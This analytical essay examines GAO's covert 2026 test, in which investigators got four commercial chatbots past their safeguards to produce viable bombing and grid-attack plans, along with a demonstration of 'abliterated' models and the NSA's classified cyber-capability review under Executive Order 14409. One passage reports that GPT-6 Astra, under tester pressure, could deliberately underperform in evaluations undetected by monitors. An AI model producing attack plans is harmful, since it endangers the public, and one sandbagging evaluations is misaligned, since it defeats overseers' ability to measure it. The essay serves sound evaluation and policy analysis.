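GAO formed a special team for covert work in 2005. According to GAO's *Investigative Operations* (2007), the team tests federal agencies at Congress's request without warning them. In one operation, investigators carried counterfeit documents and posed as employees of a fictitious company. After a test, the team tells the agency's officials what happened and suggests remedies if necessary. In testimony to Congress, GAO (2007) said these operations had produced "irrefutable evidence" about how agencies cope with threats under "live" conditions. That description is fair if the claim is only that a weakness exists, because one investigator who gets a mock bomb past a checkpoint proves that it can be done.

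Measuring how often a safeguard fails takes many tests. DHS's inspector general ran 70 tests at airport checkpoints, and screeners missed mock explosives or banned weapons in 67 of them, according to results that leaked in 2015. The inspector general, John Roth, warned Congress that tests of certain systems had shown no improvement after 115 audits in eleven years and billions of dollars spent on aviation security technology. The Council on Foreign Relations links the longer airport queues of early 2016 to the reforms and retraining that followed the tests.

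A smuggler caught at an airport may go to prison, but a chatbot user who is refused can usually ask again, so a single refusal shows little about what the user will eventually obtain. Chatbot tests are also harder to score, because someone has to judge whether a plan would work, whereas testers can simply observe whether a mock bomb gets through security. Unlike a mock bomb, a workable plan is dangerous even when testers requested it, so they can't safely publish it.

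Government evaluators usually test a model by arrangement with its developer, often through special access. A covert tester uses the public product and faces its filters and the staff who suspend suspicious accounts, so the test measures how alert the company is as well as how often the model refuses. Airport officials had to retrain thousands of screeners to fix the weaknesses found there. A company can change its chatbot for every user overnight, but until it does, every user has access to the same weakness.

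### GAO's test of spring 2026

GAO is the "audit, evaluation, and investigative arm of Congress", according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Performance Plan*. It is not a security agency, collects no foreign intelligence, and can't order an AI company to do anything. It normally audits the government itself. Kevin Walsh, its director of IT and cybersecurity audits, said the chatbot test was something of a departure, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

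Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked GAO to describe how people could use commercial AI tools to threaten national security and the economy. Mascaro (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, that the audit ran from December 2025 to October 2026. The GAO report, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (GAO-27-108814), is dated October 16 and was released publicly on November 18.

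GAO investigators tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used platforms as of April 2026. After talking with experts, they chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario and labelled them A to D to hide which company's product had produced which result. GAO tested each platform once, on its assigned scenario.

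All four produced information that GAO judged someone could use to carry out an attack. Two produced plans for a bombing, and the other two produced plans for attacking substations, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan named specific targets. Both bombing plans gave an exact date and time, while one of the substation plans gave only a season and the other gave no timing.

Every platform produced potentially feasible information in less than 12 hours, though GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, a consultant's account of the full report, writes that GAO had decided to end each test as soon as a platform produced such information, or after 24 working hours without any. A person who kept going might therefore have ended up with a better plan.

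GAO's requests triggered safeguards on every platform, including refusals, removal of information and account suspension. Brinsa reports that the investigators' first prompts, taken from published sources such as NIST, failed on all four platforms. The investigators then got past the safeguards with what GAO called common techniques. A developer that had tested its model only against published prompts would have concluded that its safeguards worked.

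GAO withheld the techniques, the prompts and the technical details of the attacks for safety reasons. It gave companies the findings on request.

### How GAO judged the plans

According to Brinsa, GAO called a plan viable if someone could probably carry it out using what the platform had supplied. An attack based on a viable plan could still fail because of traffic, weather or the police.

The investigators then checked the plans as far as they safely could. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reported that they consulted the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad about the bombs. They consulted about the grid attacks with a director at an association of electric companies who works on keeping the power running in emergencies. Walsh said that experts confirmed the suggested explosives would detonate and the grid attacks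 would have an effect. The investigators also looked for the suggested materials on sale, photographed them, and checked whether buying them would trigger reporting requirements.

Visits to the suggested sites turned up mistakes. One platform had put roads in the wrong place, and at another site high walls would have made the targets hard to see. An attacker could correct such errors by making the same visits. But the errors show that the chatbots hadn't removed the need for reconnaissance, which takes time and is one of the stages at which somebody may notice a plotter.

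GAO didn't build a device and acknowledged that it couldn't verify every step, so its evidence rests on the judgement of a few specialists who read the plans and were well qualified to judge them. A stricter check would have asked specialists to grade the chatbots' plans mixed with plans that people had written without AI, not knowing which were which.

### What the companies replied

All four companies (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok) told GAO that their products had improved since the test. Google pointed out that GAO had used earlier models. Anthropic didn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, but it said it couldn't verify GAO's results and disputed the comparison between models. SpaceXAI said it "continues to work diligently" on safety with each new model.

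Anthropic is right about the comparison. Investigators tested each platform only once, on one scenario, so a platform that provided a bombing plan might have refused to help in the grid scenario, or might have refused the same investigators a week later. The complaint about verification is also reasonable, since a company can't fix a weakness it can't reproduce. But OpenAI seems to have found the conversations in its own records, because it told GAO it had reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses.

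Google is right that the test used earlier models, but that doesn't show that newer ones do better. The testing took place in the spring and the results became public in November, and AI companies replace their models faster than that. The same objection would apply to almost any AI audit that takes months of interviews and review. The companies' claims of improvement may be correct, but nobody has published a repeat of the test. GAO is best placed to run one because outsiders don't have its prompts.

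The most revealing reply came from OpenAI, which counted three of the 325 responses, or about 0.9 per cent, as falling short of its current policy. The investigators obtained a plan even though ChatGPT would score about 99 per cent on a typical scorecard.

Both can be true. If each response independently has a 0.9 per cent chance of containing something it shouldn't, the chance of at least one failure in 325 responses is about 95 per cent. Even if OpenAI cut the failure rate to one response in a thousand, that chance would still be about 28 per cent. In real conversations, responses aren't independent, because a persistent user learns from each refusal, so a per-response score is an even worse guide to what the user can eventually obtain.

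FedScoop, citing Walsh, reported another company count that supports the same conclusion, but did not name the company. Its representatives told GAO that a third of more than 300 prompts had received benign answers, a third had been refused, and a third had been redirected towards something less harmful. "That's almost showing off their safeguards, right?" Walsh said, before pointing out that GAO had still got what it wanted.

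Companies can also act after the conversation. When testing had finished, one company suspended the covert account. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the following day, though GAO couldn't tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. Late detection has some value if the remaining preparations for an attack take weeks, because a company that recognises a plan the next day can still call the police. Brinsa is therefore too harsh in treating such measures as too late on the grounds that the plan had already "left the building". OpenAI says it made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny, but nobody outside the company knows how many of those concerned a real plot.

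### What four successes in four tries show

If GAO had drawn its four attempts at random from a large pool of similar ones, the exact 95 per cent interval for the pool's success rate would run from about 40 per cent to 100 per cent. The lower limit is 39.8 per cent because, at that rate, the chance of four successes in a row is 2.5 per cent. The same calculation for the 67 successes in 70 airport tests gives a lower limit of about 88 per cent.

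GAO's attempts weren't a random sample, however, so the 40 per cent doesn't estimate the success rate for any real population of attempts. GAO took the most popular platforms, chose the scenarios, and had its own investigators make every attempt. Only the assignment of scenarios to platforms was random. This kept GAO from matching an easy scenario to a platform it expected to fail, but it didn't make the investigators typical of terrorists or the two scenarios typical of attacks. GAO's report described the sample as not statistically significant, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *GAO's Chatbots Produced Attack Plans* (2026), a machine-written comparison of the press coverage.

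GAO's score may be too high or too low as a guide to real attackers. The investigators posed as ordinary people with limited knowledge of AI, but they were professionals with colleagues, paid subscriptions and dedicated time. A real amateur might give up after a few refusals. But a committed plotter can spend more than 24 working hours, try all four platforms instead of one, and use models with weaker safeguards than any of them.

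The test shows that in spring 2026 the safeguards on all four leading chatbots could fail against a patient user who knew some common techniques. One success per platform is enough to show this, just as getting one mock bomb through airport screening is enough to show that the screening can fail. Walsh said more broadly that the products are "not fully in the control of the companies" that run them. The test concerned misuse, since a person was asking for the plans throughout, although Walsh's wording suggests loss of control.

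Hassan went further than the evidence when she said that a terrorist can log on and in less than 12 hours "walk away with a concrete playbook". GAO showed that its own staff could do this, but it didn't study how many terrorists could or how many would try. Hassan will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027 and has promised that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks.

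Other evidence shows that some people do try to use AI for violence. ABC News mentions gunmen in Florida and Canada who, according to the authorities, used AI to plan mass shootings. It also mentions a disclosure by Anthropic that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with the help of its model. Such cases help indicate how likely people are to make an attempt, which no test of a chatbot can measure. The yearly DHS terrorism assessment that Pfluger proposed would collect them systematically. The cases alone don't show that the gunmen would have been any less dangerous without a chatbot.

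### The demonstration for House members

On April 22, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee invited all members of the House to a closed-door session on "jailbroken" AI, models whose built-in safeguards have been removed or defeated. The presenters came from the National Counterterrorism Innovation, Technology, and Education Center (NCITE), a DHS-funded university research centre. The committee later reprinted Politico's account in *ICYMI—Politico* (2026).

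NCITE distinguished between "censored" models, such as Claude and ChatGPT, and "abliterated" ones, in which someone has disabled the mechanism that makes a model refuse. In the research it gave reporters, users asked one model of each kind for the same plan to attack a public event. The censored model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. At the session, members could ask a variety of American and foreign models their own questions, but the presenters concealed the models' names.

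The audience reacted strongly. The committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said that one model had answered a question about a violent crime in under three seconds. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, said models without safeguards had even answered a question about making a nuclear bomb. But any fluent model can produce an answer about nuclear weapons, and a member of Congress can't tell a correct answer from nonsense. Most of the people in the United States who could work in the weapons laboratories, and Politico didn't report that anyone had checked the answers.

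A demonstration uses an example chosen to show that something can happen, while measuring how often it happens requires researchers to decide beforehand what they will try and what will count as success, and then to report every failure. GAO did much of this when it fixed the scenarios and a stopping rule, defined "viable", and sent investigators to check the results. But it ran each test only once, so its work falls somewhere between a demonstration and a measurement. NCITE's side-by-side comparison usefully gave both models the same request, but one request to two unnamed models is an illustration rather than a measurement.

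The demonstration nevertheless drew attention to a problem that GAO's test didn't cover. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on their companies' computers, so a company can tighten a filter or close an account. An abliterated model may run on somebody's own machine, where no company is watching. If such models are good enough for planning an attack, better safeguards on ChatGPT will mostly lead determined plotters to use them instead.

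A lot therefore depends on how much worse the stripped models are than the best commercial ones. NCITE's comparison, as Politico described it, covered how readily the models answered but not how good their answers were. The committee also said that extremists are increasingly turning to models without safeguards. Data on that shift would be valuable evidence about the threat, but the committee's announcement gave no figures.

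### Hours instead of weeks

GAO said that the information in the attack plans wasn't new, but that the platforms assembled it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". This claim of uplift is plausible, because chatbots also save much of the searching and sorting in everyday tasks such as planning a holiday.

However, GAO didn't measure how much time the chatbots saved. It had no comparison group, such as a second team of investigators with the same assignment and only a search engine. The recorded time was less than 12 hours, but "weeks or months" is a judgement about how long the work would have taken without chatbots. If a second team had finished in three days, the time saved would have been much smaller, though the findings about the chatbots' safeguards would be the same.

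Faster planning shortens only part of a plot. Suppose a plotter needs three weeks to plan an attack and another eight to get materials, build a weapon and find the nerve to use it. A chatbot that cuts the planning to two days makes that stage more than ten times as fast, but shortens the whole plot by only about a quarter, from 77 days to 58. If most plots fail during those eight weeks, the number of successful attacks may hardly change.

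A good counterargument is that speed mainly increases the number of attempts. Many people who think about violence never act, and three weeks of tedious research gives them time to lose interest, confide in a friend or attract attention. A plan that arrives the same evening removes that delay. Analysts could miss this effect entirely if they looked only at whether chatbots make attacks more sophisticated. GAO's test provides no evidence for or against this argument.

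### A trial with a comparison group

The clearest contrast with GAO's work is a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet. In a real laboratory, participants attempted five tasks that together represented the work of producing a virus from genetic material. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and investigators didn't know which participants had AI help.

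The main measure was whether a participant completed a core set of the tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The researchers found no significant difference on this measure or on any single task.

| | GAO's covert test | Trial by Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI models | Four commercial chatbots of spring 2026 | Models of mid-2025 |
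| People | GAO investigators | 153 novices |
| Assignment | Obtain a plan for a bombing or a grid attack | Carry out biology procedures by hand |
| Comparison without AI | None | 76 people with the internet only |
| What counted as success | A plan judged viable after expert and site checks | Finished laboratory work |
| Successes | 4 of 4 | 4 of 77 with AI, 5 of 76 without |

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helped, because too few people finished for it to detect a moderate effect. A standard calculation from these counts puts AI's effect on the success rate between a drop of about 10 percentage points and a rise of about 7, and a 7-point rise would have doubled the rate.

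Other results suggested some benefit from AI. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also found signs that people with AI got further through the intermediate steps.

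The trial's other serious limit is that it used models from mid-2025. By December 2026 these are several generations old, and a trial with current models might well come out differently. The participants were also novices, so the result doesn't cover a trained biologist who is missing one piece of knowledge. The trial does show that a model can score well on written biology questions without enabling beginners to succeed in the lab, where they fail because they contaminate samples or handle them clumsily.

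These findings are consistent with GAO's. GAO's investigators tested whether a patient person could get prohibited help from a commercial product, while Hong and colleagues tested whether people with access to AI accomplished more than people without it. The difference in subject probably matters too, because language models are good at producing written plans, but cell culture requires skilled hands. A trial of attack planning could show a large uplift even if a trial in a biology laboratory showed none.

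### Safeguard failure without uplift, and uplift without safeguard failure

A safeguard can fail without giving the user any uplift, as when a chatbot recites a recipe from a textbook the user already owns. A chatbot might also help a plotter get much further without breaking any of its developer's rules, for example by translating a manual, organising a budget and drafting letters.

Agencies that confuse safeguard failure with uplift from innocent-looking requests will choose the wrong remedies. A developer can address safeguard failure by training the model to refuse more reliably, monitoring whole conversations instead of single answers, and suspending accounts sooner. Those measures do little about innocent-looking requests, which the developer can't block without also turning away translators and accountants. Controls on explosive ingredients, or better protection for substations, would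 work against both problems and against plotters who never use AI.

GAO's result is strong evidence that commercial safeguards can fail, so an analyst estimating the risk of a bombing can't count on them to keep a determined person from getting a plan. It is only weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, and the analyst can't calculate a new probability of a successful bombing from it.

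GAO could better measure how much a chatbot helps an attacker by adding the group it left out. Working in a secure room, volunteers with no special training could plan an attack on an invented target, half of them with a chatbot and half with only a search engine. The bomb squad commander could grade the plans without knowing which tool each volunteer had used. GAO would have to keep the plans secret, but it could publish the grades and the hours each group took.

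## The classified test of hacking ability

GAO's investigators tested chatbots that were already public. Under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the government tries to measure a model's hacking ability before its developer releases it. The NSA director decides which models are capable enough to need early review. CISA helps design the test, and its director advises on the decision but can't veto it.

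Section 3 of Trump's order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the agencies 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified benchmarking process and a voluntary framework. The benchmarking process measures models against tests and thresholds that only people with security clearance may see. The framework sets terms on which developers can show the government their unreleased models.

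### Who designs the test and who decides

Three officials share the design work: the Treasury Secretary, the defence secretary (acting through the director of the NSA) and the Secretary of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). Treasury's inclusion is less surprising given that, in section 2, Trump also gave it the lead in forming a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. The three officials must consult others, including the director of NIST, so the government's main measurement body has only an advisory role in designing the test.

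| Official | Designing the test and the framework | Deciding what counts as a covered frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Designs | Decides |
| Director of CISA | Designs | Advises |
| Treasury Secretary | Designs | No stated role |
| National Cyber Director, in the White House | Advises | Advises |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Advises | Advises |
| Director of NIST | Advises | No stated role |

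A covered frontier model is one whose cyber capabilities pass the classified threshold. The order is unclear about exactly what the NSA's director decides. The agencies must "determine the threshold at which an AI model should be designated", and the next sentence gives "such a determination" to the director. On a strict reading, the director sets the threshold, and section 3 doesn't assign anyone to apply it to a particular model. Most commentators take the director's power to cover both, which makes sense because a threshold has no use until someone applies it. On either reading, the director can overrule CISA.

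The threshold concerns hacking ability alone, so a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but wrote poor attack software wouldn't qualify. Biden's order set a public figure of 10^26 operations, which a developer could check for itself before training had finished. Trump's order gives no such figure, so a developer has to ask whether its model qualifies. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests a compromise in which the tests stay classified but officials publish a simple screen, based on computing power or capability, that developers could use to judge whether to expect a review. The screen would sometimes be wrong, but a small company could use it to plan.

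### One model's path through the process

Suppose that an invented company, Northgate, has nearly finished a model called Kestrel. Its path through section 3 might look like this.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Voluntary? |
|---|---|---|
| January 11 | Northgate's own tests show that Kestrel writes working attack programs, so it asks the government whether the model qualifies | Yes |
| January 18 | Northgate lets government testers run the classified tests on Kestrel | Yes |
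| February 1 | The NSA's director consults the other officials and designates Kestrel a covered frontier model | No, Northgate has no say in the designation |
| February 8 | Northgate gives the government access for a 30-day review | Yes, and it could offer fewer days |
| March 5 | Northgate and the government agree on six trusted partners | Yes |
| March 10 | The partners receive Kestrel and start looking for flaws in their own software | Yes |
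| April 14 | Northgate puts Kestrel on general sale | Northgate picks the date |

The 30-day period ends when the trusted partners receive the model. Press accounts often describe it as 30 days before public release, as Breaking Defense (2026) did on the day of the signing. Here the public gets Kestrel 65 days after the government's review begins, because Northgate gives its partners five weeks of early access. The order sets no minimum for that access, so Northgate could have given them one day. Axios reported in May that an earlier draft called for developers to share models at least 90 days before public release. By June, the order instead set a maximum of 30 days.

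The designation is the only step that doesn't need Northgate's consent, and the order provides no appeal against it. In practice, the company still has a good deal of control, because the NSA can't test a model it can't use. If Northgate had said nothing and put Kestrel on sale in January, NSA staff could have opened an account and tested it like any other customer. The director could then have designated it, but it would have been too late for an early review.

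There is a gap between the second and fourth rows of the table, because the 30-day access applies to models that are already covered, but the NSA needs earlier access to find out whether a model is covered. Section 3 leaves the length and terms of that earlier test to the framework. It also does not provide for a verdict at the end of the 30 days. If reviewers found something alarming on March 9, they could ask Northgate to wait, but the order itself rules out any licensing requirement and would give them no power to make it wait.

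### Choosing the trusted partners

Trusted partners receive a covered model before everyone else so that they can repair their systems, as selected firms did with Mythos Preview. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, describes the order as a response to such company programmes, including OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. The order also gives the government a role in choosing who takes part.

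It contains no criteria for the choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a policy proposal by Mingyan Liu, recommends that NIST consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. That seems right, because early access is much more useful to some organisations than to others. A browser maker that finds a flaw can send a fix to every user, whereas a hospital that finds the same flaw can only report it and wait for a fix.

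Trump told DHS to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Vivek Chilukuri, commenting for the think tank CNAS (2026), doubted that these organizations would benefit much. Many have barely caught up with the security practices recommended ten years ago, and if a model lists 400 flaws, they still need people to fix them. They mostly need fixes from better-equipped partners.

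Published criteria would also protect competitors from each other. If one of two rival security firms gets a powerful model five weeks early, it can sell a service that the other can't match. The firm without early access currently has no public standard to cite when it asks why it was left out.

### What tests of hacking ability measure

The NSA's tests are secret, but AI companies publish results from tests with the same purpose. Most cover one or more stages of an attack: finding a flaw in software, writing an exploit (a program that uses the flaw), and combining several exploits to take over a computer. Testers also record how much human help the model needed. A model that needs an expert at every stage adds little to what the expert could do alone, while one that needs no help can work on many targets at once.

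OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra, which the company released that September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can write exploits for publicly known flaws. OpenAI didn't fully trust the result, because a model may have seen the answers in its training data (contamination). It therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also found and used two flaws that nobody had asked it about and that the software's makers didn't know existed.

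Experts then had Astra attack a well-defended browser and operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the computer as soon as somebody opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. These trials are closer to real hacking than a benchmark is, but they are slow, and two groups of experts may not get the same result.

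OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached "Critical", the company's own threshold for cyber capability. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's staff had to judge whether the evidence met either condition, because neither is a test score. The NSA's director presumably has to make a similar judgment, unless the classified threshold is a single number.

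A single threshold score would be risky because scores depend heavily on the test. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, Astra, which scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, scored 42.4 per cent on another test, ExploitGym. It would have exceeded a 50 per cent threshold on only the first test.

Scores also depend on which version of the model the testers use. OpenAI's published results on the V8 flaws come from the version it offers to approved security specialists, which has looser restrictions than the ordinary product. That is the right version for measuring ability. OpenAI measures safeguards separately. In tests where users tried to trick the model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusals wouldn't take a model below the order's threshold, because the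 threshold concerns capabilities.

A more recent difficulty is that a model may do badly on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without the monitors detecting it. This doesn't show that Astra hides its ability unprompted, but it does mean that a low score is weaker evidence than a high one. A model can't break into a hardened browser by accident, but it may fail for many reasons, including testers giving it poor tools or too little time.

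### Why the threshold needs updating

Trump told the agencies to "develop and maintain" the benchmarking process, so they are supposed to keep it current. The order sets no schedule for updates.

Suppose the NSA starts with 50 hacking tasks and covers any model that completes at least 30 of them. In the first year, the best model completes 32 and no other model reaches 30. A year later, ten models complete at least 30, so the NSA has ten models to review instead of one. Three of the ten complete all 50 tasks, and their scores can't show whether one of them is far more dangerous than the other two.

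Harder tasks would fix the first problem. They would also replace tasks whose solutions had entered training data, which is why OpenAI used recent flaws. The number of models is a separate problem. The NSA could cut its workload by raising the threshold from 30 tasks to 45, but workload alone doesn't justify the change, because a model that completes 32 can still do everything that worried the agency a year earlier. A higher threshold makes sense if defenders have repaired the relevant flaws or if attackers can get the same ability elsewhere, because early review would then achieve less.

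The threshold should sometimes be lowered, because people keep building better tools around existing models. A model that completed 25 tasks last year might complete 35 with this year's tools. A review before release can't measure that later improvement, so the NSA would need to retest some models that it had previously left uncovered.

### The August framework

A White House official said that the framework was complete by the August 1 deadline (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, and on August 4 officials briefed them and a few other companies, including Meta and Nvidia. The administration still hadn't published the document in mid-October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026), so what is known about its contents comes from people who were at the briefing or heard about it.

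Those people told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered frontier model must be closed (the developer doesn't release the model's weights), have state-of-the-art capabilities, and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risks". A source told Axios in September that the government's definition amounted to telling companies "you know what I mean".

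The framework's definition differs from the text of the order, which bases coverage on a measured level of hacking ability. "State-of-the-art" is a relative standard. If three companies release equally dangerous models a few months apart, the last may no longer be state of the art when it appears, though it could do just as much damage as the first. The classified threshold may settle such cases, but the public can't tell how the threshold fits with the framework's definition.

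The exclusion of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, is harder to defend. A company can withdraw a closed model after release, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Early review is therefore most valuable for the models that the framework leaves out. There is a practical explanation for excluding Chinese developers' models. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a scheme of voluntary cooperation "was never going to be the right tool" for them. But that doesn't explain why American developers of open-weight models shouldn't have the option. Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that officials at the August briefing said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

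Officials also asked for models that are as close as possible to release. Reviewers learn more about what customers will get by testing a nearly finished model, but the developer then has less time to change anything. By that point, the company's own staff may also have been using the model for months. During the review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees' access would be limited. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, took "employees" to mean the developer's own. If so, a company would lose some use of its best model for up to a month. Several officials, rather than a single office, would carry out the review.

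The precautions matter because the government would be collecting several companies' most valuable secrets. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that gathering sensitive model details and data on cyber threats in federal systems could attract attackers.

### Models that the government has reviewed

The administration tried part of this process before the framework existed. In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on June 26, and the administration cleared a broad release on July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing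 System*. In a statement reported by The National (2026), OpenAI called the preview a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

Astra is the clearest public case since the agencies finished the framework. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had reviewed the model. Altman said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it." On September 3, OpenAI released Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to paying customers within days, giving those organisations only a short head start.

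Altman didn't say whether the NSA's director had designated Astra a covered frontier model, how long the review took or what the reviewers found. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but attributed the delay to its own work on safeguards. Outsiders therefore know that Astra crossed OpenAI's threshold but not whether it crossed the government's. It probably did, since it can break into hardened browsers.

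A week before Astra's release, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency was talking to many leading developers, but he didn't name them. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) noted that his remarks didn't establish that the review programme was fully operating or that any company had yet supplied a model through it.

### The case for outside assessors

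The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. If the classified tests contain a mistake, such as a task that every model fails because the testers set up the software wrongly, nobody outside the process can notice it. The director has to consult other officials, but they may not have the staff to check the tests, and the director can ignore their advice.

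Deliberate manipulation of the threshold may be a bigger worry than honest mistakes. Defense One reported that Kosiba told a conference the NSA wanted "access to all the models" and intended to use that access. Designating a model triggers the request for early access, so an agency that wants new hacking tools has a reason to set the threshold low. Suppose the threshold is 30 tasks and a new model that interests the agency completes 28. The director could lower the threshold to 27, and the developer would have no way to know. There is no public evidence that anything like this has happened. The order makes access subject to rules on how the government may use a model, but those rules are in the unpublished framework.

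The Federation proposes that the defence department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research and development centres, which universities, nonprofits and companies run to do research for government agencies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* counts 42. The Federation's candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute and a centre that the nonprofit MITRE runs. They have secure buildings and staff with experience in computer security, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. An assessor would examine the evidence, but government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when they approve cloud computing services.

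The proposal would take up scarce time. If an assessor needed ten days, that would be a third of the 30-day review. It would also cost money, and Trump's order came with no new funding. The Federation accepts that the proposal would be a burden but considers it manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts. More people would also see both the secret tests and the unreleased models, which raises the chance of a leak.

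The centres are also only partly independent. They have no stake in whether OpenAI or Anthropic succeeds, but each must have a long-term relationship with the agency that sponsors it, and the Federation's candidates already work for the agencies whose judgement they would check. A centre that gets most of its income from the defence department may hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its test is badly designed. It would probably still report technical errors, since doing so is unlikely to cause much offence, but it would be less reliable on whether the threshold is too low.

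In SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* (2026), Rajeev Gupta, a co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, suggested a different arrangement, in which AI companies would supply money and experts to a joint body and the government would supply the authority. The body would be modelled on the one the American nuclear industry set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. This would ease the staff shortage, but the body would depend on the companies whose models it tested, a problem the research centres avoid.

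In a less demanding version of the Federation's idea, a research centre could inspect the tests each time the NSA revised them and rescore a sample of past models once a year to see whether it got the same results. Assessors would not take part in individual reviews, so no developer would have to wait for them, but a mistake about a particular model might be discovered only after that model's release.

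### The case for the NSA

The NSA's staff have experience breaking into networks, and they know things about foreign hackers' targets and methods that the government can't share with a university or a standards body. A test built on that knowledge could measure whether a model would help with the attacks that matter most, while a public test has to rely on flaws that are already widely known.

Secrecy also keeps the tasks out of training data, so the NSA should have less trouble with contamination than OpenAI had with ExploitBench. This works only if the agency runs the tests on computers it controls, because a developer that hosted the tests could record every task.

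The agency can also compare test scores with practical experience. The New York Times, as cited by Defense One, reported that the NSA has used Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to judge how well the model finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. If a model does well on the benchmark but is useless against a real network, the NSA is likely to find out. This experience is the agency's best qualification as an evaluator, but the same work creates a conflict of interest because it gives the agency a reason to want new models early.

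Finally, a single official can decide quickly, and a wrong decision should do limited damage while the process remains voluntary. If the director designates a harmless model, its developer loses some time and can decline to take part. This argument gets weaker if companies start to feel they can't refuse.

Representative Lori Trahan, a co-sponsor of a bill that would give oversight of frontier models to a civilian-led body, told Nolan that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Most of the NSA's advantages concern building and running the tests, so they are a weaker argument for letting its director alone decide how much hacking ability justifies asking a company to hold back a product. That threshold depends partly on how fast banks and power companies can repair their systems, which Treasury and CISA are better placed to judge. Trump could leave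 the testing with the NSA and require all three agencies to agree on the threshold.

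## What is kept secret, and the case for and against

Executive Order 14409 makes only the process for measuring models' hacking ability secret. By November 2026 the government was also withholding the Commerce centre's evaluations and the rules for companies submitting their models. Disclosing some of these would do much more damage than disclosing others, so it helps to consider them separately.

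| Information | Who can't see it | What disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | Developers, researchers and the public | Let developers train on the answers, and show attackers which methods the NSA takes seriously |
| Thresholds | Developers and the public | Let a developer adjust a model to score just below the line |
| Results for a named model | Customers, state governments and other researchers | Point attackers to the most useful model or the weakest safeguards |
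| Rules of the process | Everyone except the companies that officials have briefed | Show how the government guards the models it borrows |
| The fact that a test took place | Customers and rival companies | Reveal an unreleased product, or spoil a covert test that is still running |

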